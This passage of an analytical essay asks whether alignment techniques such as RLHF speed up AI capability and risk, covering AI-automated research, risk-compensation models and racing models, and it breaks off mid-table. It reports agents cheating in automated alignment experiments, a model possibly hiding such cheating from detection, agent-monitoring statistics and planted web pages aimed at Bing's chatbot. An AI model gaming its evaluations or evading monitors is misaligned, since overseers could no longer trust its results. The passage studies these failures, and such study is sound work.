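The obvious substitute was supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it this way on good conversations. He thought it succeeded mainly because anyone could use its chat interface and because most people hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. ChatGPT suddenly made people aware of that progress, and he expected that GPT-4's release would otherwise have done so.

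Two OpenAI models from 2022 offered a partial test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on answers that people had written or rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences. A user who had tried to converse with text-davinci-002 found it unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Neither comparison isolates RLHF, since OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models.

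Habryka argued mainly that it would be very hard to write training examples that reliably stopped a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano blamed the earlier failures mainly on much weaker underlying models. Another participant suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent bad ones. That seems the most plausible account, and it supports Habryka on the commercial question, because a large company may refuse to release a chatbot that is usually excellent but occasionally appalling.

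In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for insulting and threatening users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, using the next best method. Habryka relied on this guess to conclude that RLHF was the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another commenter also found Gwern's account believable, but thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier supervised models did not. Habryka offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone.

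Sydney could also search the web, and some users were planting pages for it to find, a kind of attack ChatGPT didn't face at the time. Sydney is therefore poor evidence about how well supervised training could have worked, though it does show how much a company stands to lose from a badly behaved chatbot.

### Whether others would have built RLHF anyway

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and might have dropped the idea if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove a commercial obstacle. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano's circle.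 He said that before ChatGPT, the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

Another objection to Christiano's defence was that if others would have built RLHF anyway, alignment researchers did no good by developing it, as well as no harm. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that his team had started before RLHF was worth much money. On this view, if other companies would have had RLHF working by mid-2023, for example, alignment researchers gained six years to study it, while the industry got ChatGPT only about seven months early.

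He admitted that his team had wasted part of this head start. The more ambitious techniques it planned to build on RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other, needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. The team could have worked on methods suited to small models while it waited for others to develop RLHF. He considered this the best argument that his early work had achieved little.

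All the leading labs now use RLHF, so Christiano was probably right that it would have come eventually. But the harm from alignment research speeding it up depends on how much sooner it came. Alphabet's lab DeepMind, which Habryka didn't mention, announced a chatbot trained with RLHF about two months before ChatGPT, so the method was already spreading. But DeepMind could build on published alignment research, so its example doesn't show how long other companies would have taken to develop RLHF without that research.

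Christiano also argued that even if RLHF did speed things up, an overhang would cancel most of the benefit of holding it back. Holding back a useful technique leads people to underestimate what AI can do, and they then catch up abruptly when they find out. A commenter answered that the catch-up isn't inevitable, since people could decide at that point not to rush.

### What revenue and spending since 2023 support

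AI companies' sales now far exceed anything in the 2023 argument. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, and the company passed that in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, it was taking in $10 billion every 54 days.

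These figures support Habryka's general claim that AI which does what customers want can attract enormous investment to the industry. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, almost all for computing. That is more than his highest estimate for the entire industry's investment in 2023, although the commitments are future obligations and his estimate covered a single year. Christiano's remark that RLHF mattered little for revenue now looks badly outdated if it applies to training models to follow instructions in general, though he did say that RLHF would become more important.

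The same figures make it harder to believe that ChatGPT's release in 2022 changed the course of AI by itself. Growth was faster in the third and fourth years after the release than in the second, and Todd attributes much of the recent increase to Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and links it to reasoning models. This pattern fits well with Christiano's view that underlying technical progress matters more than individual products. But early investment in ChatGPT may have helped pay for the later progress, and revenue figures can't show what would have happened without it.

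The revenue channel also has limits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss. Its revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising about 144% the quarter before.

### Models that do AI research

Christiano defended RLHF partly on the grounds that it made models more useful without adding the capabilities most relevant to risk, so it could affect risk only indirectly. This distinction between usefulness and danger is harder to draw now than it was in 2023, because models have become useful for building better models.

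Alignment matters here because a researcher has to check a model's work. If a task takes *h* hours by hand, checking the model's attempt takes *c* hours, and the model succeeds with probability *p*, then delegating the task takes an average of

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h* hours,

assuming that the researcher redoes every failure by hand and that the model's own time costs nothing. Take an eight-hour task and a model that succeeds 90% of the time. If it reports its failures honestly and checking takes an hour, the average is 1.8 hours. If it sometimes disguises its failures and checking takes four hours, the average is 4.8. An honest model that succeeds only 60% of the time would need 4.2 hours, so it would be more useful for research than the more skilful but less honest one.

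By 2026, labs were delegating a lot of work to AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February.

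"Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic calculated its figure. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to complete autonomy. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration between people and AI or higher, and none as fully autonomous. Claude's ratings of its own role are weak evidence for the exact percentage, but the increase since February is large enough that it probably reflects a real change.

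Estimates of the resulting speed-up vary widely. In a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, respondents typically thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and had tripled their speed. METR gives tentative reasons to think even the lower figures are too high. Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

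METR also measured Anthropic's progress from benchmark scores, in the review that McCandlish discussed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and concluded that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. This measurement is better evidence than the staff's estimates. The difference between 12 and 1.9 suggests that people overestimate how much AI helps them, or that faster individual work doesn't translate directly into better models, quite possibly both.

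None of these figures isolates the contribution of alignment. Much of the acceleration must come from the models' skill at research, but Anthropic's monitoring data suggest that reliability matters too. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, and that its live monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people examined only the 50 or so most serious. If the agents had misbehaved much more often, Anthropic would probably have had to assign more staff to check them or run fewer agents.

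### Automated alignment research

AI systems can also do alignment research, and this might let safety keep up with capability. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak model trains a stronger one. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

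(trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60, and the strong model scores 80 with ideal training and 75 when taught by the weak model, the result is 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days refining the best existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of AI work and cost about $18,000. The agents' best method did well on new mathematics tasks (0.94) and moderately well on programming (0.47). But it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong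 model to pick that answer.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took the idea closer to ordinary safety training. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and checked the scores before trying again. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero instead of the 60% an ordinary average would give. They rejected any method that significantly reduced general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

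The agents found effective methods for all ten faults. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because each person had one attempt and the agents' result was the best of about 150. But an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

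In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic says is around 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The trial covered only the ten chosen faults, and nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

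If results like these hold up, they would reduce the cost and delay of alignment, the two kinds of tax least likely to be negative. They would also shorten the time between building a more capable model and having one that seems safe enough to sell. Little in the procedure is specific to safety, so an agent that can propose a training method, test it and improve on the score could do the same for programming.

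Automation will probably help capability research more, because capability is usually easier to measure. Anthropic's April report notes that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems, and Anthropic expects the main bottleneck in alignment to become the design of good tests. The effect on overall speed can be large. If AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes

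1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

times faster. With a tenfold speed-up on 80% of capability research and 40% of alignment research, both invented shares, capability would advance about 3.6 times as fast as before and alignment about 1.6 times. Chen and colleagues raise a related concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour, but some serious failures may appear only after days of work by an agent, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

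The way labs divide their resources could widen the gap between capabilities and alignment work. A critic of OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research argued in December 2022 that labs would use AI assistants mostly for capabilities, where they already assigned most of their researchers. The critic estimated that OpenAI then had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment. An assistant that tripled everyone's output would leave that ratio unchanged but increase the gap from 70 researchers' worth of work to 210. The critic also expected labs to justify each more powerful assistant by saying it would be better at alignment research.

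Agents' mistakes may be a bigger problem than their speed. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. They warn that a model trying harder to avoid detection might succeed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could fail even if no AI system tried to sabotage it. Many important questions in alignment have no benchmark and are hard for people to judge, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The lab would then be confident that its next model was aligned when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established benchmarks partly to avoid this danger, and they caution that their results may not apply to research that is harder to supervise.

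## How a single developer responds when AI becomes safer

A developer that holds its AI back for fear of an accident has less reason to do so once the AI becomes safer. It may build a more capable system or release an existing one more widely, and the added danger can cancel some or all of the improvement. Economists call this risk compensation. In addition to its effects on capability and revenue, RLHF may have had this effect by making models reliable enough that some labs felt comfortable releasing systems they would otherwise have kept back.

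### Evidence from drivers

In the best-known example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. This is sometimes called the Peltzman effect.

Compensation can be partial, complete or more than complete. Suppose a safety device would cut road deaths from 10 to 5 per million drivers if nobody drove differently. If people respond by driving faster and deaths fall only to 7, the faster driving has cancelled 40% of the benefit. If deaths stay at 10, it has cancelled all of the benefit, and if deaths rise to 12, the device has backfired.

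Some of the strongest evidence for a large effect comes from NASCAR stock-car racing, which Sobel and Nesbit studied in 2007 and Pope and Tollison in 2010. But many studies in other areas, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's work, have found little or no compensation.

The economist Philip Trammell, who has applied the idea to AI, gives two reasons not to dismiss it on those grounds. The first is an old thought experiment in which governments ban seat belts and every steering wheel has a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. People would obviously drive more carefully. The second is that compensation can be slow. Drivers need time to notice that cars have become safer and to change their habits, and speed limits also take time to change, so a study that ends early could miss most of the effect.

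The spike shows that drivers respond to very large changes in danger, but not how much they respond to an ordinary safety improvement. The delay in their response is a better reason to doubt the negative studies, although it also means that a safety measure saves lives until drivers adjust. None of this evidence measures how much AI companies would respond.

### Trammell's model

Trammell's model has one developer, which chooses how capable to make its AI and how widely to deploy it. The AI then either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The model uses four quantities:

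- *C* is capability, including how widely the developer deploys it. Trammell measures it by its value to the developer, so one more unit of *C* is whatever increase makes a safe outcome one unit better. *C* = 0 is the most capable AI that carries no risk of catastrophe.
- *S* is the amount of safety work, which people outside the developer have already done.
- *P* is the probability of survival.
- *k* is the value to the developer of life without risky AI, compared with a catastrophe, which counts as zero.

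He assumes that

*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*).

More capability lowers the chance of survival and more safety work raises it. If both double, it stays the same.

If the world survives, the developer gets *C* + *k*. If it doesn't, the developer gets nothing. So it chooses *C* to maximise

*P* × (*C* + *k*) = e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

To find the best choice, take the derivative with respect to *C*:

e^(−*C*/*S*) × [1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*].

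This is zero when *C* + *k* = *S*, so the developer chooses *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is smaller than *k*, the answer would be negative, and the developer builds nothing risky. Otherwise, putting *S* − *k* back into the formula for survival gives

*P* = e^(−1 + *k*/*S*).

The table shows what the developer chooses, and the resulting chance of survival, for three values of *k*.

| Safety work (*S*) | *C* if *k* = 1 | *P* if *k* = 1 | *C* if *k* = 0 | *P* if *k* = 0 | *C* if *k* = −1 | *P* if *k* = −1 |
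| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.37 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 2 | 0.37 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 4 | 0.37 | 5 | 0.29 |

When *k* = 1, safety work lowers the chance of survival. Raising *S* from 2 to 4 would increase that chance from 0.61 to 0.78 if the developer kept capability at 1, but the developer triples capability, and the chance drops to 0.47. When *k* = 0, the developer considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, and its response exactly cancels the safety work. Only a developer that considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe responds weakly enough for safety work to help. Trammell reasonably considers a positive *k* most likely.

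### Why more safety can mean less survival

In this model, safety work lets a developer have more capability at the same risk. A developer that accepts a 0.61 chance of survival can have one unit of capability at *S* = 2 and two units at *S* = 4. Trammell compares this with a subsidy that lowers the price of carrots, where carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. Shoppers will probably buy more carrots, but they may buy more or fewer potatoes, depending on whether they see the two as substitutes.

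A positive *k* makes the two closer substitutes. The developer adds capability until another unit would raise the value of a safe outcome by the same percentage as it would lower the chance of one. Doubling *S* halves the percentage loss in survival from each unit, so the developer stops when the percentage gain has also halved, which happens when *C* + *k* has doubled. Because *k* is fixed, *C* must more than double. Capability then grows faster than safety work, and survival becomes less likely.

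The developer is right, by its own values, to take the extra risk. With *k* = 1, its expected value rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89 as *S* goes from 1 to 2 to 4. For someone who values the world without AI much more, say at *k* = 10, the same decisions reduce expected value from 10 to about 6.7 and then 6.1. So whether the outcome is bad, and not just riskier, depends on how far the developer's preferences differ from other people's.

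A commenter on Trammell's work doubted that AI developers and safety researchers have very different preferences. Many safety researchers also hope for enormous benefits from AI, and the commenter thought the two groups mainly disagreed about the size of the risk. Trammell still expected their preferences to differ, for example because some people care mainly about the next few decades and others about the distant future. But he accepted that disagreement about risk could matter more.

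A developer that underestimates the risk is more dangerous, but underestimating it alone doesn't change the direction of the result. If the developer always believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they really have, and *k* = 1, the true chance of survival still falls from 0.37 at *S* = 1 to 0.22 at *S* = 2 and 0.17 at *S* = 4.

Compensation gets worse if the developer overestimates each safety gain. Take *k* = 0 and suppose a new technique doubles *S* from 1 to 2, but the developer believes *S* has quadrupled. The developer then raises capability from 1 to 4, and the chance of survival falls from 0.37 to 0.14 instead of staying level. An alignment technique that mainly removes visible faults could easily cause this error, because the product would seem to improve more than its safety did.

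The results also hold for some formulas other than the exponential, such as *P* = *S*/(*C* + *S*). Trammell also considered the objection that survival should decline very slowly at first, since many uses of AI pose no existential threat. He tried *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S*, which is flat near *C* = 0. With *k* = 0, the developer chooses *C* = √(*S*/3), and the chance of survival is two-thirds, again regardless of how much safety work is done.

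The timing of safety work matters more. In the model, the developer sees this work before choosing *C*. If safety researchers instead improve a system after the developer has fixed its capability and release plans, the developer can't offset any of the improvement. Real cases fall somewhere in between, because developers adjust later releases but seldom respond immediately. The model also leaves out the developer's own safety work. A developer might do less of it when outsiders do more, which would reduce the benefit even if capability didn't increase.

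### What happens at the performance boundary

So far we have assumed that the developer always gains by adding capability, as long as the risk is acceptable. In practice, computing power is expensive and returns diminish, so beyond some level, called the developer's performance boundary, more capability wouldn't be worth the cost even if it were perfectly safe. The boundary moves outward as technology improves, but at any given time it limits how much capability the developer will add in response to safety work.

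Suppose *k* = 1 and the boundary is at *C* = 3. The developer's choice of *C* follows the earlier formula until *S* reaches 4, then stays at 3.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of survival (*P*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 |

As AI becomes safer, survival first becomes less likely and then more likely. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Early improvements made flying safe enough to become popular, and deaths rose. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little reason to offset this by flying recklessly, which would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money.

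Distance from the boundary may also explain why compensation seems stronger in motor racing. Driving slightly faster can win a race, so racers who hold back for safety give up something valuable. Trammell gives heroin as an example of a product very far from its boundary. Its danger keeps most people away, and he expects that if it became as safe as alcohol, it would eventually be more popular than alcohol and kill more people than heroin does now.

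A sharp boundary exaggerates the change at *S* = 4. Trammell points out that gaining the last bit of value near a maximum usually requires a large increase in capability, and therefore in risk. A developer would therefore stop slightly short of the boundary, and more safety would always bring the developer a little closer to it. The change at *S* = 4 is then more gradual, but most of the benefit of safety work near the boundary should remain.

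### When one technique improves both safety and capability

Trammell's *S* is pure safety work, which makes a given system safer but doesn't help anyone build a better one. An alignment technique with a negative tax can do both, so it may also move the performance boundary. Trammell's model doesn't cover this, but a simple extension can illustrate it.

Suppose a technique multiplies safety work by *a* and the performance boundary by *b*. If the developer works at the boundary before and after adopting it, capability rises from *C* to *bC* and the chance of survival becomes

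*P* = e^(−*bC*/(*aS*)).

Risk falls only if *a* is greater than *b*, meaning the technique improves safety by a larger factor than capability. If it improves both by the same factor, risk stays the same. The table uses invented numbers, starting from *C* = 1 and *S* = 10, with *k* = 1 throughout.

| Technique | Safety work | Boundary | Capability chosen | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
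| None | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.905 |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 1.5 | 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.928 |
| *a* = 1.2, *b* = 1.5 | 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.882 |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 30 | 20 | 30 | 19 | 0.387 |

The techniques in the second and third rows both raise capability by half, so they would look the same to a customer, and sales figures can't show which one is safer. But one reduces the chance of catastrophe from 9.5% to 7.2%, and the other increases it to 11.8%.

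In the last row, the technique makes so much more capability available that the developer no longer wants all of it. The developer stops at *C* = 19 because going further is too dangerous. After that, extra safety work leads the developer to choose more capability, as in the original model. Raising *S* from 20 to 25 would raise the developer's choice to *C* = 24 and slightly lower the chance of survival, to 0.383.

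If fear of an accident already keeps the developer below its boundary, *b* makes no difference, because the developer wasn't using all the capability available to it. But raising *S* still has the usual effect and can backfire. A coupled technique is therefore most likely to help when the developer is at its boundary and the technique moves that boundary only slightly.

The factor *b* should include only the speed-up that would not have happened otherwise, so it stays above 1 only until product engineers would have found the same capability gain themselves. After that, any improvement in safety is a net benefit. The factor *a* refers to safety from catastrophe, which is much harder to measure than a fall in rude or invented answers. RLHF clearly made models more useful, but its effect on the risk from much more capable systems is unknown, so nobody can say with confidence which row it belongs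 in.

### Whether developers hold back at all

The strong backfire result requires a developer that keeps capability or deployment well below what it would choose if safety were no concern. A commenter told Trammell that developers weren't showing this restraint, and might never show it if they went at full speed until they succeeded or caused a disaster. In that case they would have no restraint to relax as AI became safer, so safety work would simply reduce risk.

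Trammell largely agreed about the present. He had no firm view on whether compensation was a large problem for AI, and he thought AI systems were not yet capable or dangerous enough for safety to hold developers back much. But he thought there was a good chance this would change. If a developer could build something that offered utopia but might kill everyone, it would probably stop far short of what was technically possible, and every improvement in safety would tempt it to go further. By 2026, some developers were delaying training and releases over safety failures, which makes such restraint less hypothetical than it was.

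The commenter also thought that much safety research would avoid the problem even in a world of restraint. The greatest danger there might come from whichever developer was least worried and pressed ahead, so research that gave everyone a similar picture of the risk could be very valuable. Tests of dangerous capabilities help provide that picture without making a system safer. If they show that a system is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer has a reason to choose a lower *C*.

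*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why such tests depend on restraint. Much AI safety research evaluates risk, and an evaluation is far less useful to a developer that can't hold back even when the result is bad. A developer that can hold back can use evaluations to avoid a dangerous release, but direct improvements in safety may encourage it to go ahead with one. If the developer can't hold back, those improvements reduce risk by their full amount.

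Restraint can also mean going more slowly instead of stopping at a lower level of capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a lab that can use less of its computing power for capability research, or pause that research while safety research continues. At full speed, the lab uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety research, and takes 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later level of capability.

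A lab that goes slowly reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger there. Suppose a lab would spend two months at some level, with a 1% chance of disaster each month. At half speed it would spend four months there, so slowing down reduces the risk at that level only if the extra knowledge cuts the monthly chance to below about 0.5%. Trammell's model leaves out this longer exposure because its only danger comes once, when the developer deploys the system. It is therefore also a simplification to treat holding back as always safer.

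### A climb to Armageddon

Safety measures might also increase the harm even if the developer's behaviour doesn't change. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that preventing small failures can give an AI system time to become powerful enough to cause a much larger one.

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. Cappelen and colleagues apply this to AI in four premises:

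- An AI safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will probably be.
- Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
- People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a sterile scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

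The argument works only if failure is certain, as a made-up example shows. Suppose AI gains one unit of power each year, and the harm from its first failure equals its power at the time. Each year until it fails, its chance of failing is 20% without a safety measure and 10% with one. The table shows the expected harm from the first failure if the dangerous period lasts 10 years, 20 years or forever.

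| Dangerous period | Expected harm without the measure | Expected harm with the measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 20 years | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Forever | 5 | 10 |

Over ten years the measure helps, because it raises the chance of avoiding any failure from 11% to 35%. Over longer periods, the extra harm from late failures outweighs this benefit. So the argument is weakest if people only need to get through a limited dangerous period, such as the time until they solve alignment or agree to stop developing more powerful AI.

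Failure isn't inevitable, even over an unlimited period, if safety improves fast enough. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance of ever failing stays below 20%. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply "optimism" and doubt that safety can keep improving so quickly, because it relies on fallible people, regulators and equipment, and because near-perfect safety, unlike destruction, needs precise control. They argue that using AI to improve safety may not help enough, since a brief period in which AI's power to harm exceeded its protections could be disastrous.

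These serious difficulties make failure likely at most, not certain. The threshold of 10,000 deaths is also a problem. An accident of that size is quite believable over a long enough period, but people could survive it and respond. An accident that killed everyone would rule out any response, but it is much harder to be sure that one will happen.

The philosophers also consider reducing the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. They accept that some measures do both. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, make climbing easier and also let a falling climber slow her fall. A similar measure for AI might let a system become more powerful before it fails and still reduce the expected harm. They are more pessimistic about measures meant to soften an AI catastrophe, because these depend on the same fallible people and equipment, and some damage can't be undone. If such a measure happens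 to delay the failure, it also gives the AI time to grow more powerful.

### Replies to the climbing argument

In online replies to Cappelen and colleagues, one reader asked whether the argument assumed its conclusion. Another thought it had overlooked a pause or halt in development, the main safety measure that people such as Yudkowsky were calling for. A pause would keep AI from becoming more powerful, so the argument gives no reason to oppose it. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their view.

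A third reader called the argument excellent and admitted that their own alignment proposals were vulnerable to it, but added that people were rushing ahead even without any promising alignment methods. The climber's fall ends her climb, but a company might patch its AI system after an accident and continue, as might everyone else. Withholding a safety measure prevents a larger disaster only if the earlier failure it would have prevented makes people stop or become much more careful.

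The argument also involves judging safety measures by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case where this gives the wrong answer. A terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city, and someone can prevent only the attack on the village. Preventing it makes the first attack larger, because the town is now hit first, but it saves lives. They answer that AI differs because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen regardless. The distinction is fair, but it fits awkwardly with their premise that failure is certain.

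They add that saving people along the way could bring the final disaster forward, since AI that seems safe would attract more funding and progress faster. This is the revenue channel again, and it is probably a stronger argument than the climbing one because it doesn't assume that failure is certain. But it holds only if the extra money increases danger faster than the safety measure reduces it.

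Kirk-Giannini's *Is Alignment Unsafe?* offers a better standard of comparison, although it answers a different argument. The philosopher Inchul Yum had claimed that progress on alignment would probably make the world less safe, because AI that is easier to control is also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini replies that an alignment method improves safety if a safe outcome is more likely with it than without it. Harms that would happen either way, such as surveillance based on better computer vision, don't count against the method. The comparison must include both the catastrophes that alignment might prevent and the misuse it might enable.

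By that standard, withholding safety measures is justified only if there is reason to expect that early accidents would lead to a safer world. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) gives one possible reason. Serious accidents could persuade a complacent public to support a ban on more capable AI, so preventing them might reduce the chance of a ban that humanity needs. The paper suggests putting more effort into using accidents to win support for such a ban.

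In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred find the reasoning appealing but doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could describe a deadly malfunction as a fixable technical fault, while a near-extinction event might come too late for a ban. A dangerous AI might also give no warning, behaving well until it was powerful enough to act. They think it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary.

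Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally important sense. They want to move resources towards turning accidents into effective policy after they happen, and they accept that this might make accidents somewhat more likely. They also say they never claimed that alignment was extremely unlikely to succeed. Cappelen and Hawthorne also helped write the climbing argument, so this reply makes it harder to read the certain failure described in that argument as a forecast that AI will destroy humanity.

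## How rival developers respond when AI becomes safer

A company with competitors has another reason to trade a safety improvement for capability. Even if it is content with its current system, it needs one better than its rivals'. Researchers have modelled this kind of race between companies and between countries. In most of these models, competitors can offset some or all of a safety gain, but when this happens and whether AI can end up more dangerous than before vary between models.

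### The safety-performance tradeoff model

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model in an August 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive version and opens with a hypothetical puzzle. Safety researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every relevant company and government, but the systems that companies deploy a few years later are as risky as ever.

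In the model, companies compete to build AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for performance, within the limits of its technology. A company with a higher-performing system is more likely to beat its rivals and earns more, provided nobody causes a disaster. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance less dangerous. Companies could keep the extra safety, but they can also build systems that used to be too risky, and a company that holds back may lose to a rival that builds them.

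A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how this can use up the whole breakthrough. Two companies choose capabilities *C*₁ and *C*₂. As in Trammell's model, each avoids disaster with probability e^(−*C*/*S*), where *S* is the safety work available to both. If neither causes a disaster, one of them wins a prize worth 1. The loser gets nothing, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The first company's chance of winning is its share of the total capability, so its expected payoff is

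e^(−(*C*₁ + *C*₂)/*S*) × *C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂).

A company with no rival would take almost no risk here, because it would win the prize anyway. With a rival, it adds capability until a little more would raise its chance of winning by the same percentage as it would lower the chance of avoiding disaster:

1/*C*₁ − 1/(*C*₁ + *C*₂) = 1/*S*.

If both companies reason this way, each chooses *C* = *S*/2. The chance of avoiding disaster is then e^(−1), or about 0.37, however much safety work anyone has done.

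Say *S* doubles from 2 to 4. Both companies start at *C* = 1, and if they stayed there, the chance of avoiding disaster would rise to 0.61 and each company's expected payoff would rise from 0.18 to 0.30. But either company could do slightly better by raising its own *C* to 1.56 while its rival stayed at 1, which would win it the race 61% of the time and raise its payoff to 0.32. Its rival has the same incentive, so both end up at *C* = 2, with the same risk and the same payoff of 0.18 as before *S* doubled.

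### When companies reach the performance boundary

Competition stops offsetting safety gains when more capability becomes prohibitively expensive. In the SPT model, small safety improvements may therefore leave total risk unchanged, and risk starts to fall only once companies reach the performance boundary. In the simplified version in the table, that boundary is *C* = 3. The last column shows what would happen if both companies ignored the danger and always worked at the boundary.

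| Safety work (*S*) | Capability each company chooses | Chance of no disaster | Chance if both ignore the danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
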